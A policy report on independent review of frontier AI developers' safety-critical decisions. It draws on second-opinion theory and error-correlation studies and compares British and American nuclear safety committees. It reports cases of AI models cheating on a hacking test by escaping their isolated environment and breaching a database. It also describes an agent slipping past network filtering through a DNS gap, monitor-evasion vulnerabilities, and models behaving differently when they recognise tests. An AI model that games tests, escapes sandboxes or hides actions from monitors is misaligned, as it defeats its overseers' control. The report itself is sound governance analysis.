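# Independent expert review of safety-critical decisions by AI developers

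## Safety-critical decisions at AI developers and the two ways of checking them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They regularly make safety-critical decisions, which are choices that could cause or prevent severe harm, such as whether to release a new model or switch off a safeguard. Developers make nearly all of these decisions themselves. California and the European Union require them to document how they assess the risks, but the developers still weigh the evidence and decide whether the risks are acceptable.

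Outsiders could check a developer's safety-critical decisions in two ways. A referral procedure requires the developer to submit certain decisions to named outside experts, the reviewers, before acting on them. A court can also examine a decision, but usually only after it has taken effect and someone has complained.

### The decisions

A developer creates a large model in a training run, in which computers adjust the numbers that make up the model (its weights) until it performs well. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model repeatedly attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. The developer faces six kinds of safety-critical decision around this work.

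1. Starting or continuing a large training run. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in August 2026. The largest run it had planned stayed on hold after that, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), while staff tried out the safeguards on smaller ones.
2. Internal deployment, meaning the developer's use of a model in its own work, often before any customer sees it.
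3. Public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company held back because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.
4. Publishing a model's weights, which lets anyone download the model and run it without the developer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed such a release in July 2025 with the remark, reported in Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*, that nobody could take the model back once it was out.
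5. Weakening a safeguard, or a danger threshold that the developer has published.
6. Resuming work after an incident has stopped it.

A check that begins at public release misses the risks of internal deployment, which can be serious even though no outsider uses the model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under internal testing, including versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails, had cheated on a test of hacking skill. They escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and also hosted the answers to the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the episode to a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight. Internal deployment could also cause harm more slowly. Models now write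 much of the code that goes into their successors (over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, by the company's own count), so a model with a hidden flaw could spoil the research meant to catch it.

### Who decides now, and on what papers

Most large developers have published a safety framework that sets out which risks the company measures and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks tend to include conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the framework. METR found capability thresholds in nine companies' frameworks and safeguards for deployment in twelve.

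A threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model rated Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whatever its plans for release. Astra was the first model to reach Critical, a rating OpenAI gave it for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes the rating to the model's ability, with the right tools, to find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The threshold determines when the company must ask whether its safeguards suffice, but somebody still has to judge what "sufficiently" means.

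Two other kinds of document inform that judgement. A risk report is a developer's written assessment of how dangerous its current models are and why it considers the risk acceptable. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the model report it prepares under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to comply with Californian and European law. The company commits to recording why it accepts the remaining risk and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether the report needs an update, but it allows exceptions, for instance when it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

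A safety case is a narrower check. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is useful because it makes its assumptions explicit, so a reader can see which of them would undermine the argument if false. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases. In guidelines from September 2026, quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

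At OpenAI, staff test a model and write two reports, one on its capabilities and one on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads both reports, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. Senior leadership, led by the chief executive, may approve or reject the recommendation, and a safety committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI "may solicit" the opinions of outside experts to assist the advisory group, but it is not required to ask for them or wait for them.

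OpenAI has previously had a check that came closer to requiring a second party's approval. In 2023 it described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, that had to approve either company's deployment of any model above a certain capability threshold. GPT-4 was the first model to go through it. The board did not review decisions about training, and Microsoft was not a disinterested reviewer, since it was OpenAI's investor and commercial partner.

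Changes to the rules follow a similar internal route. The company's lawyers oversee changes to the governance framework, material changes go to the board committee, and the company publishes a list of changes with reasons within 30 days after the update. The Decoder reported that OpenAI has also reserved the option of adjusting its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise. A company can therefore lower the standard for all later decisions, the most consequential kind of decision on the list, before any outsider hears of it.

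In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns about whether the model kept to what users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. Researchers mostly applauded the decision. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, did too, but he said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. The same objection applies equally to decisions to release a model.

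### The pause of 20 September to 1 October 2026

OpenAI's pause that autumn illustrates the whole process. On 20 September the company was training an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, to find obscure information. The agent had no permission to use the live internet, and its web traffic went to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the agent had to find a particular person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. Its search tool returned irrelevant results, so it wrote code to query other search engines, but those requests failed. It then inferred that the question might come from BrowseComp, a benchmark for web-searching agents, downloaded the benchmark's questions and scoring script from the stored web, and searched them for an answer.

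That also failed, and the agent began to probe its network connection. A web proxy blocked its first attempt to contact a public chatbot. But the agent reached a chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and sent it a simple question about France, then 18 requests for help with the task. OpenAI's automatic shut-off did not trigger. Staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. In August the company had told its teams to pause any activity behind a serious alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

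The run's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did alert staff, but the alert did little good because nobody acted on it for two and a half hours. Neither assumption covered a delayed response.

After stopping that run, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would restart them only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. It also said it would not resume training the model involved.

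Work restarted on 1 October. The evidence came mainly from teams of OpenAI's own AI agents, which the company had set to break out of its research environments. OpenAI had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging and authentication, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services. Some of the weaknesses let agents escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the software and tightened the network. It concluded that the tests had found no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they did from the company's monitors, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This conclusion doesn't rule out a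 route that takes effort or one that the monitors would notice.

Who decided to restart is less clear. OpenAI's announcement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), uses "we" and names no officer or committee. It came three weeks after the restart. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published a separate pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the organisations had not verified the fixes.

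OpenAI set the conditions for the restart, gathered the evidence and judged that it met them. Outsiders could only read about it afterwards. This does not make the restart a mistake. The red-teaming looks serious, and the company volunteered many embarrassing details.

The company has since added internal safety reviews. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a review to move from one stage to the next. Reviewers look at different things at each stage. During research, when nobody can yet rely on the model to behave well, protection comes chiefly from isolation and monitoring, and frontier models are trained without live internet access. Once staff use the model, it may reach the wider internet, the company's Slack messages and its code, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*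 summarises, so safety depends more on the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Every research job that involves agents must also link to an approved safety case, and a central system called Control Room can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026).

OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, which is some evidence that they constrain the company. But they are still internal. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, which leaves open how often either happens.

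### What each check would have done

Reviewing a decision differs from testing a model. A test produces evidence about how the model behaves, but that evidence is always partial, and somebody still has to decide what it justifies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible situation, and that models sometimes recognise a test and may change their behaviour. In one OpenAI study, models that did a lot of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what a test is meant to check) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Most outside experts who now work with developers do testing, including the assessors from four organisations whom OpenAI has agreed to let work inside the company.

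A yearly audit looks back over a period and checks whether the company followed its rules and whether the rules were adequate. OpenAI assesses its own governance framework in this way at least once every 12 months. An audit in 2027 could establish that the red-teaming of September 2026 took place as described, but by then the restarted training would have been running for months. In a review of a decision, reviewers examine a single choice, with its evidence and alternatives, while the choice is still open.

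A referral procedure for the restart would have worked roughly as follows. Some time before 1 October, OpenAI would have given the reviewers a revised safety case, the red-team findings and a list of repairs. The reviewers could have checked the repairs for themselves, asked why the automatic shut-off had failed and whether it now worked, and pressed the company to justify the word "trivially" in its conclusion. They might have agreed to the restart, proposed conditions, or advised waiting. The review would have delayed the company's most important work, and perhaps some safety research, since the pause covered evaluation as well as training.

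A court would probably have reviewed the restart only after some later harm. Courts cannot take up a decision on their own initiative, so somebody with the legal right to sue would have had to bring a case. A judge can order a company to wait, but an applicant in late September would have known about the pause and its conditions and almost nothing about the evidence, which OpenAI published on 23 October. In a case brought after a harm, the court could have compelled the company to produce internal documents, put its executives under oath and asked whether they had taken reasonable care, which is more than an expert panel can usually do. If the restart had gone well, there would have been little to sue over; the September escape itself amounted to 19 messages to a chatbot. The threat of a lawsuit can still influence a decision in advance, because executives who expect to defend a restart before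 a judge have a reason to examine the evidence more carefully first. A suit by California has since given OpenAI's executives grounds to expect this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the suit cites 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face breach.

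## When a second opinion improves a decision

An outside review is worth the delay only if the reviewers catch mistakes the developer misses, and they don't always. In *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule (2011) explains in general terms when they do. His subject is lawmaking (second chambers of parliament, judicial review, the confirmation of officials), but most of the reasoning applies to any decision that one body makes and another checks.

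Second opinions can be optional, as when a patient chooses to see another doctor, or compulsory. Oregon's assisted-dying law, for example, let a patient obtain lethal drugs only if two doctors agreed that the illness was terminal. Second opinions can also be advisory or binding. American statutes often require an agency to consult a committee but leave the agency free to disagree, sometimes provided it gives its reasons. They can cover the whole question or, like a specialist's opinion, only part of it. At OpenAI, outside views are optional and advisory. A referral procedure is compulsory by definition, but it could be advisory. It could also cover only part of a decision. Biologists, for instance, might review only the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon.

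A second opinion can come from the same person. Vermeule cites experiments in which people estimated a quantity, waited, and estimated it again. The two guesses together were more accurate than one guess, and more accurate than two guesses made in quick succession, because people keep their second guess closer to the first when they have just made it. So a developer could get some of the benefit by waiting a few weeks and reviewing its decision again. But two people generally do better than one person trying twice, and the developer would still have the same interests and most of the same blind spots.

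### Benefits and costs

An old argument for a second opinion is that it gives decision-makers time to cool off. In a Roman story, a woman whom Philip of Macedon had condemned while drunk appealed "to Philip sober", and defenders of upper houses of parliament have made a similar case. At an AI developer, the pressure to decide hastily is more likely to come from a launch date or a rival's new model. A second opinion helps in this way only if it comes last and from someone who doesn't feel that pressure.

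Diversity of judgement is a different benefit, because it doesn't require the second opinion to be better than the first. When several people estimate an unknown quantity and their errors are unrelated, some guess too high and others too low, so the average is closer to the truth. Averaging can also remove systematic biases if different people have different ones. People with different expertise also notice different things, as a network engineer and a virologist would when reading the same file. For safety reviews, this probably matters more than averaging. Averaging several people's estimates of the risk would not have found the gap in OpenAI's DNS filtering unless one of them had thought to look there.

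Vermeule also lists legitimacy as a benefit, meaning public confidence that a decision is correct. If two bodies with opposing biases approve the same thing, citizens who can't inspect the evidence have some reason to trust the result. This benefit mostly depends on the other benefits, since reviewers who never catch anything give the public confidence it shouldn't have. Review can also reduce public confidence, because a release that goes ahead over the reviewers' objections may look worse than one that nobody reviewed.

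The drawbacks of a second opinion are fees, delay and deadlock. Fees are likely to be the smallest of the three for a company that trains frontier models. Delay can be serious, and in an emergency it can make a decision come too late to prevent harm. Staff who want to stop a runaway agent, for example, should not have to wait for anyone's opinion.

If a second opinion is only advisory, disagreement creates no legal problem, because the decision-maker can consider it and still decide. If both opinions are binding, disagreement can cause deadlock, so someone has to set a default. The usual default is that nothing happens unless everyone agrees. That works well for a proposal to publish a model's weights, but very badly for a proposal to tighten a safeguard, because leaving the safeguard as it is would be the dangerous option. Averaging the two opinions doesn't help much either, because a developer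 can't half-publish a set of weights, although reviewers can sometimes propose a limited release or extra monitoring.

A second opinion is more likely to be worthwhile when the first decision-maker is less accurate and the reviewer is more accurate. High stakes justify more delay, but Vermeule measures stakes by how much the options differ, rather than by how important the subject is. Releasing a model slightly more capable than one already on the market may be a low-stakes choice by this measure, even if both models are dangerous.

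The prospect of review also changes the first opinion. A doctor who expects a colleague to check a diagnosis may take more care, which researchers call the sentinel effect. The doctor may instead choose a diagnosis the colleague is sure to accept, or become careless because the colleague is expected to catch mistakes. All three could happen at an AI developer. Staff might write a more honest safety case because outsiders will read it, or they might meet every known reviewer expectation but leave out an odd result that nobody has asked about. Vermeule concludes that theory can't settle which effect is strongest. This report covers the measured evidence from medicine and elsewhere later.

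### Why independent errors matter most

A second opinion can correct a mistake only if the reviewer doesn't make the same one, so its value depends largely on whether the reviewer's errors are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, covers yes-or-no questions on which each voter is more likely right than wrong and the voters' errors are independent. Under those conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. Three voters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one voter.

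Experts share mistakes mainly because they have the same training and information. Vermeule observes that asking twelve doctors instead of two does not correct an error that every medical school teaches. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv (2004), in *The Benefit of Additional Opinions*, reviewed experiments on numerical estimates and found that three to six opinions give most of the accuracy that a larger number would. That range does not account for fees and delay, so the best number in practice is usually smaller.

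Reviewers also copy other people's judgments. Suppose a reviewer has a mild doubt about a release and learns that the developer's staff, who know the model far better, have approved it. The reviewer may reasonably conclude that the staff know something reassuring, drop the doubt and approve. The next reviewer sees two approvals and has even more reason to drop a doubt. Economists call this an information cascade. Everybody in it behaves sensibly, yet the later approvals contain almost no information. A reputational cascade looks similar from outside, but people in it hide their doubts because they fear disapproval.

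Vermeule, following the political theorist Jon Elster, gives two remedies for information cascades: show the reviewer all the evidence behind the first opinion, or hide that opinion. Hiding it is awkward in a referral, because a developer that submits a release for review has already revealed what it thinks. A safety case makes this worse, since it is an argument for a conclusion. But reviewers could read the raw test results and write down a provisional view before opening the safety case.

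Neither remedy removes errors that come from shared training, and full disclosure covers only evidence that exists. A reviewer who read only the safety case for OpenAI's September training run would probably have accepted its false assumption about internet access, even without copying anyone's judgement. The reviewer would have needed to test the network to catch the error.

Researchers can measure shared error more easily in AI models than in safety experts, because a model will answer thousands of questions whose answers are already known. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, did this with AI judges, which are language models that pick the better of two answers. They used five small models with two styles of prompt, which made ten judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.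 They converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Ten judges came out as about 3.5. Under this formula the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.21 even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. This fits the three to six opinions in Yaniv's review rather well. The formula measures lost information, though, and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

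Neither greater accuracy nor coming from different developers made AI judges' errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies and were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had also found that more accurate models share more errors, but it found additional overlap between models from the same developer. Among the frontier judges of 2026, models from the same developer shared only slightly more errors than models from different developers.

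These results concern models that compare short answers, and human reviewers may be more or less independent than models. The results are directly relevant to reviewers who use AI to read the evidence. If outsiders used another company's best model to repeat OpenAI's agent-run tests of its own network, they might miss many of the same weaknesses.

Since overlap is the problem, a weaker reviewer who makes different mistakes can help more than a stronger one who makes the same mistakes. In a 1992 article on the jury theorem, Krishna Ladha gave an extreme example, which Vermeule retells. Three people who are each right 80% of the time can't be certain of the answer under any voting rule. Add two people who are right only 30% of the time, and the majority of five can be right every time, but only if exactly three of them are right on every question. This is because the five cast three correct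 votes on average (3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3), which is the minimum for a majority. If the errors are independent instead, adding the two people lowers the majority's accuracy from 89.6% to about 72%.

Nobody could recruit a panel to that specification, but Hossain and colleagues found a milder version of the effect when they added five weaker judges to six frontier ones. The larger panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%. The three best judges alone did better, at 93.3%. For a panel of reviewers, this suggests adding a competent person from another field, but not an incompetent one for the sake of variety.

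### Two checks in a row

Requiring a second approval stops some good proposals as well as bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models this trade-off with two screeners who each approve a project with probability p, independently of the other. If both must approve, the project passes with probability p². If either may approve it, it fails only when both reject it, so it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is positive unless p is 0 or 1.

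Suppose two screeners each independently approve 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones. If both must approve, 81% of good projects and 1% of bad ones pass. If one approval is enough, 99% of good projects and 19% of bad ones pass. Requiring both approvals therefore stops more bad projects but also rejects more good ones, and Sah and Stiglitz show that it becomes less attractive as the share of good proposals rises.

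An arrangement in which either party can approve a project resembles a market, where a project rejected by one firm can go to another. This is a concern for AI development because a single developer's mistake can lead to an unsafe release. If five developers each consider the same kind of unsafe release, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. A referral procedure that binds only one of the five leaves most of that risk in place.

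If outside reviewers have a veto, a release needs approval from both them and the developer. In this example, which uses invented figures, the two checks differ in quality, unlike Sah and Stiglitz's screeners. The developer's internal review passes 10% of unsafe releases and wrongly stops 5% of safe ones. The outsiders know the model less well, so they pass 20% of unsafe releases and wrongly stop 10% of safe ones. If the errors are independent, 2% of unsafe releases get past both checks (20% of 10%). If the outsiders instead miss 60% of the unsafe releases that the developer missed, 6% get past both, even though the outsiders' overall miss rate is still 20%. If false alarms are independent in both cases, the veto raises the share of safe releases that are stopped from 5% to 14.5%, because the outsiders reject 10% of the 95% that the developer approved.

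The table applies these rates to 100,000 proposals, of which 1% are unsafe.

| | Developer alone | With outsiders, independent errors | With outsiders, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe releases that go ahead | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Safe releases stopped | 4,950 | 14,355 | 14,355 |
| Unsafe releases the outsiders prevent | – | 80 | 40 |
| Extra safe releases stopped | – | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Extra stops per unsafe release prevented | – | about 118 | about 235 |

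Leaving fees aside, the review is worthwhile only if the harm from an unsafe release exceeds about 118 times the cost of wrongly stopping a safe one, or 235 times if the errors overlap. If a wrongful stop means a short delay that costs $50 million, the harm has to exceed roughly $5.9 billion, or $11.8 billion if the errors overlap. The harm from a model that helps cause a pandemic would easily exceed both thresholds, while the harm from one that gives bad tax advice would fall below them.

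The result is sensitive to every input. The 60% overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. If the correlation were 0.56, as it was among the three frontier AI judges, the outside reviewers would prevent only about 13 unsafe releases and the ratio would rise to about 735. But reviewers who miss the same dangers as the developer may also raise the same false alarms. If they wrongly stopped every safe release that the developer wrongly stopped, the ratio in the shared-errors case would fall from 235 to about 124.

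The share of unsafe proposals matters even more. If 10% of proposals were unsafe instead of 1%, the ratios would drop to about 11 and 21. This is a strong reason to refer only decisions that already look risky.

The developer can also cancel the gain from review by becoming less careful. With independent errors, its miss rate would have to rise from 10% to 50% before more unsafe releases went ahead than without review. If the reviewers still miss 60% of what the developer misses, a rise to about 17% is enough. Shared errors therefore reduce what the reviewers catch and leave less room for the developer to relax.

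### When the first opinion has a commercial interest

Vermeule assumes that everyone who gives an opinion wants the same thing, so they can disagree only about how to get it. This assumption holds fairly well for two doctors but less well for a developer and its reviewers. Although neither side wants a catastrophe, the developer earns money from a release and may bear only part of the harm.

A commercial interest can distort the developer's estimate of the risk. Vermeule's analysis still applies in that case, and the argument for review is stronger because a less accurate first opinion leaves more for the second to correct. But the reviewers must not have the same bias. In *A model of expertise*, the economists Krishna and Morgan (2001) modeled a decision-maker who consults two better-informed experts one after the other, each with an interest in the outcome. They found that consulting the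 second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, and that letting them rebut each other can bring out everything they know.

For AI, this would mean that a reviewer who also profits from the release, like Microsoft on the old Deployment Safety Board, adds nothing, while a reviewer known to be overcautious could be quite useful. But the model fits a regulator or an independent board that listens to both sides much better than it fits a developer that is both the decision-maker and an expert with a stake in the outcome. An overcautious reviewer with a veto would also stop more safe releases, which is the main drawback in the worked example.

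The interest can also change how much risk the developer accepts, which is harder to fix. In another invented case, a release is worth $50 million to the developer and the same to society. If it goes wrong, the harm is $10 billion, of which the developer would bear $1 billion. Everybody agrees that the chance of this is 2%. The developer releases because its expected loss is $20 million, less than its $50 million gain, but society's expected loss is $200 million. A reviewer has no error to point out, because the developer has weighed its own interests correctly. Advice might shame it into waiting, but otherwise something has to change its incentives or take the choice away from it.

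### How many reviewers

A developer that has to consult someone may not be safer with a large panel. In *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions*, Saul Levmore doubts the value of larger panels, at least for appeal courts, which usually sit in threes. When two judges disagree, the third breaks the tie but is no more likely to be right than the first was. Levmore would have a single judge review the lower court's decision and add a second only if the first wants to reverse it. The lower court's judge counts as a vote, so the second judge's vote still settles the case two to one.

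If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the first two agree in 68% of cases, and a third vote can't change those outcomes. Calling the third judge only when the first two disagree gives the same 89.6% accuracy as always using all three, with an average of 2.3 judges per case.

Applied to the worked example, Levmore's rule would stop a release that the developer has approved only if one reviewer objects and another, equally good, agrees. If errors are independent, 3.6% of unsafe releases would go ahead, compared with 2% under a single reviewer's veto. But the share of safe releases stopped would be about 6% instead of 14.5%, and the break-even ratio would fall from 118 to about 15. That is a large improvement for most decisions. The single veto becomes better only when the harm from an unsafe release exceeds roughly 530 times the harm from a wrongful stop, which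 may well be true of the worst cases.

Levmore's rule gives the first decision-maker a full vote because the lower court's judge is a disinterested professional, so a developer with revenue at stake has a weaker claim to one. William Ortman (2016), in *Rulemaking's Missing Tier*, argues in the other direction, that a second level of court review reduces error. In the United States, challenges to federal agencies' rules usually get one hearing before three appeal judges, while many lesser disputes go through two levels of court. Ortman expects a second level to help partly because judges who expect an appeal take more care and partly because the question gets more time and more points of view. The evidence is indirect. Judges' political leanings influence their rulings on agencies, which suggests that mistakes are common but doesn't show how many a second level would remove.

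Ortman adds that outsiders, such as Congress, can learn how doubtful a question is from whether two levels of court agree on it. An AI regulator could learn the same from a split between reviewers. The developer would learn less from a split if its executives are like the people in the experiments that Yaniv reviewed, who tended to discount dissenters and to give their own opinion more weight than anyone else's.

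## The force of the opinion: advice, a duty to explain, or a veto

If reviewers can only advise, executives who discount dissenters can ignore them. A duty to explain makes that harder because the developer must give a regulator or the public its reasons for rejecting the advice. A veto lets the reviewers block the decision. The choice among these powers affects who is responsible for the result and how much damage reviewers can do by being slow, divided or wrong.

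### A duty to explain: British nuclear sites

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to nuclear site licences. Condition 13 requires an operator to set up a nuclear safety committee and refer certain matters to it (ONR, *Licence condition handbook*, 2017).

Suppose an operator wants to alter a reactor's cooling system. It first has to check whether the change must be referred to the committee. Referrals cover whatever the other licence conditions send to the committee, any documents or safety matters that ONR specifies, and anything the operator chooses to add. In its March 2026 guide for inspectors, ONR expects operators to refer safety cases and the plant changes that matter most for safety, so the cooling system would probably qualify. The operator also submits its schedule of future referrals to the committee, which gives members a chance to notice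 what is missing.

The committee has at least seven members, at least one of them independent of the operator. It can meet only when five members are present, including an independent one. The operator appoints the members, but anyone ONR objects to has to leave. Six employees and one outsider would satisfy the rule, so the legal minimum is closer to review by colleagues than to independent review, although ONR's inspectors look for a better balance. Members may advise only in a properly constituted meeting, which makes it harder for the operator to consult them individually and report only the favourable answers.

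The operator must send ONR a full record of the discussion, including any advice, within 14 days of the meeting. If the operator intends to install the new cooling system against the committee's advice, it must notify ONR as soon as practicable and explain why. It must also record its reasons in the minutes of the relevant board or management meeting and share them with the committee's chair, who tells the members.

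The operator must notify ONR when it intends to reject the advice, so ONR may learn of the disagreement before anything irreversible happens. But Condition 13 sets no waiting period, and the operator doesn't need ONR to accept its reasons. The notice matters mainly because ONR has other powers, such as ordering a shutdown under Condition 31.

ONR counts a recommendation from the members as advice only if ignoring it could seriously harm nuclear safety, immediately or later, or put the operator in breach of its licence. Other comments go into the minutes, and the operator can reject them without notifying anyone. This keeps notices of rejected advice rare enough for ONR to take each one seriously. It also gives the operator a reason to treat an awkward recommendation as a comment, although ONR receives the minutes either way.

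An operator may prepare a faster route for safety proposals that can't wait for a committee meeting, but the committee must consider the arrangements and ONR must approve them in advance. In an urgent case, the operator consults as many members as it can, including an independent one if possible, informs ONR, and takes the matter to a full meeting at the earliest opportunity. ONR allows this route only for genuine safety problems, not for commercial convenience. Under the same restriction, an AI developer could not use the route to release a model sooner because a rival had just released one.

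The committee may recommend that the operator approve or reject a proposal, but ONR inspectors check that its terms of reference never require it to "agree, endorse or approve" one. ONR says such a requirement could undermine the committee's purely advisory role. The underlying principle is that the operator remains responsible for safety. If a committee had signed off the cooling system, managers could point to its signature after a failure, and they would have less reason to check the design thoroughly themselves. Members would also find it harder to admit a mistake later, because they would have their own decision to defend.

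ONR warns its inspectors that checking an operator's compliance with Condition 13 will not necessarily show how effective the committee is. The same would be true of an AI developer, because a regulator can easily count meetings and notices but would need considerable expertise to tell whether the reviewers had asked the right questions.

### Advice to the regulator: American reactors

In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advises the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), instead of the operator. According to the NRC, the law requires the committee to advise on the hazards of existing and proposed reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. A company needs a licence from the NRC to build a reactor, so the committee reports its doubts directly to a body that can refuse the licence. The company can't dismiss those doubts by explaining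 why it disagrees. But the committee depends on the regulator, and on the government above it, to keep asking for its opinion.

The government now asks less of the committee. *Executive Order 14300*, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing reactor may keep running. It also requires the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to "the minimum necessary" under the statute, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues.

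On 17 November 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a rule to narrow the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS). It had listed the plan in its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* as "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, the NRC will no longer have to refer licence renewals to the committee, and the committee will lose its three-yearly review of the agency's safety research. The committee will also lose the right to recommend that the NRC start writing a new rule and receive a response within 90 days, which resembled a duty to explain. The change takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026.

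The committee still exists and had nine members over the past year. The November rule sets a minimum of seven, while the statute sets only a maximum of 15. The NRC can still ask the committee for particular reviews, and the committee continues to advise on major policy. In a letter published by the NRC, it supported an overhaul of the licensing rules "at a high level" and added detailed comments. The chairmen of both bodies welcomed the November rule in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said it focuses the committee's expertise "where it matters most".

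This argument has some merit, since review is most worthwhile when reviewers see mainly risky proposals. But the NRC expects the rule to save only about $390,000 a year (at a 7% discount rate), so the case for it rests on speed and focus, and the 90-day right did little to slow licensing. The NRC kept the reviews it believes the statute requires and dropped the others, which suggests that the role of AI reviewers would be more secure if a statute set out their duties. Even that protection is limited, because Congress can change the statute. Keith (2026) reported in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* that the House of Representatives had passed a bill to change the committee's role. As of mid-November, the bill was waiting for the Senate.

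### A veto inside OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees its release decisions, has something close to a veto. OpenAI made it an independent oversight body, chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University (The Decoder). It had four members in November 2025. Kolter told the Associated Press that its concerns covered the whole range of safety and security issues, well beyond existential risk (Fortune, 2025).

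The committee's power gained legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware conditionally agreed not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the committee in the nonprofit and provides for a contract giving it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own safety framework.

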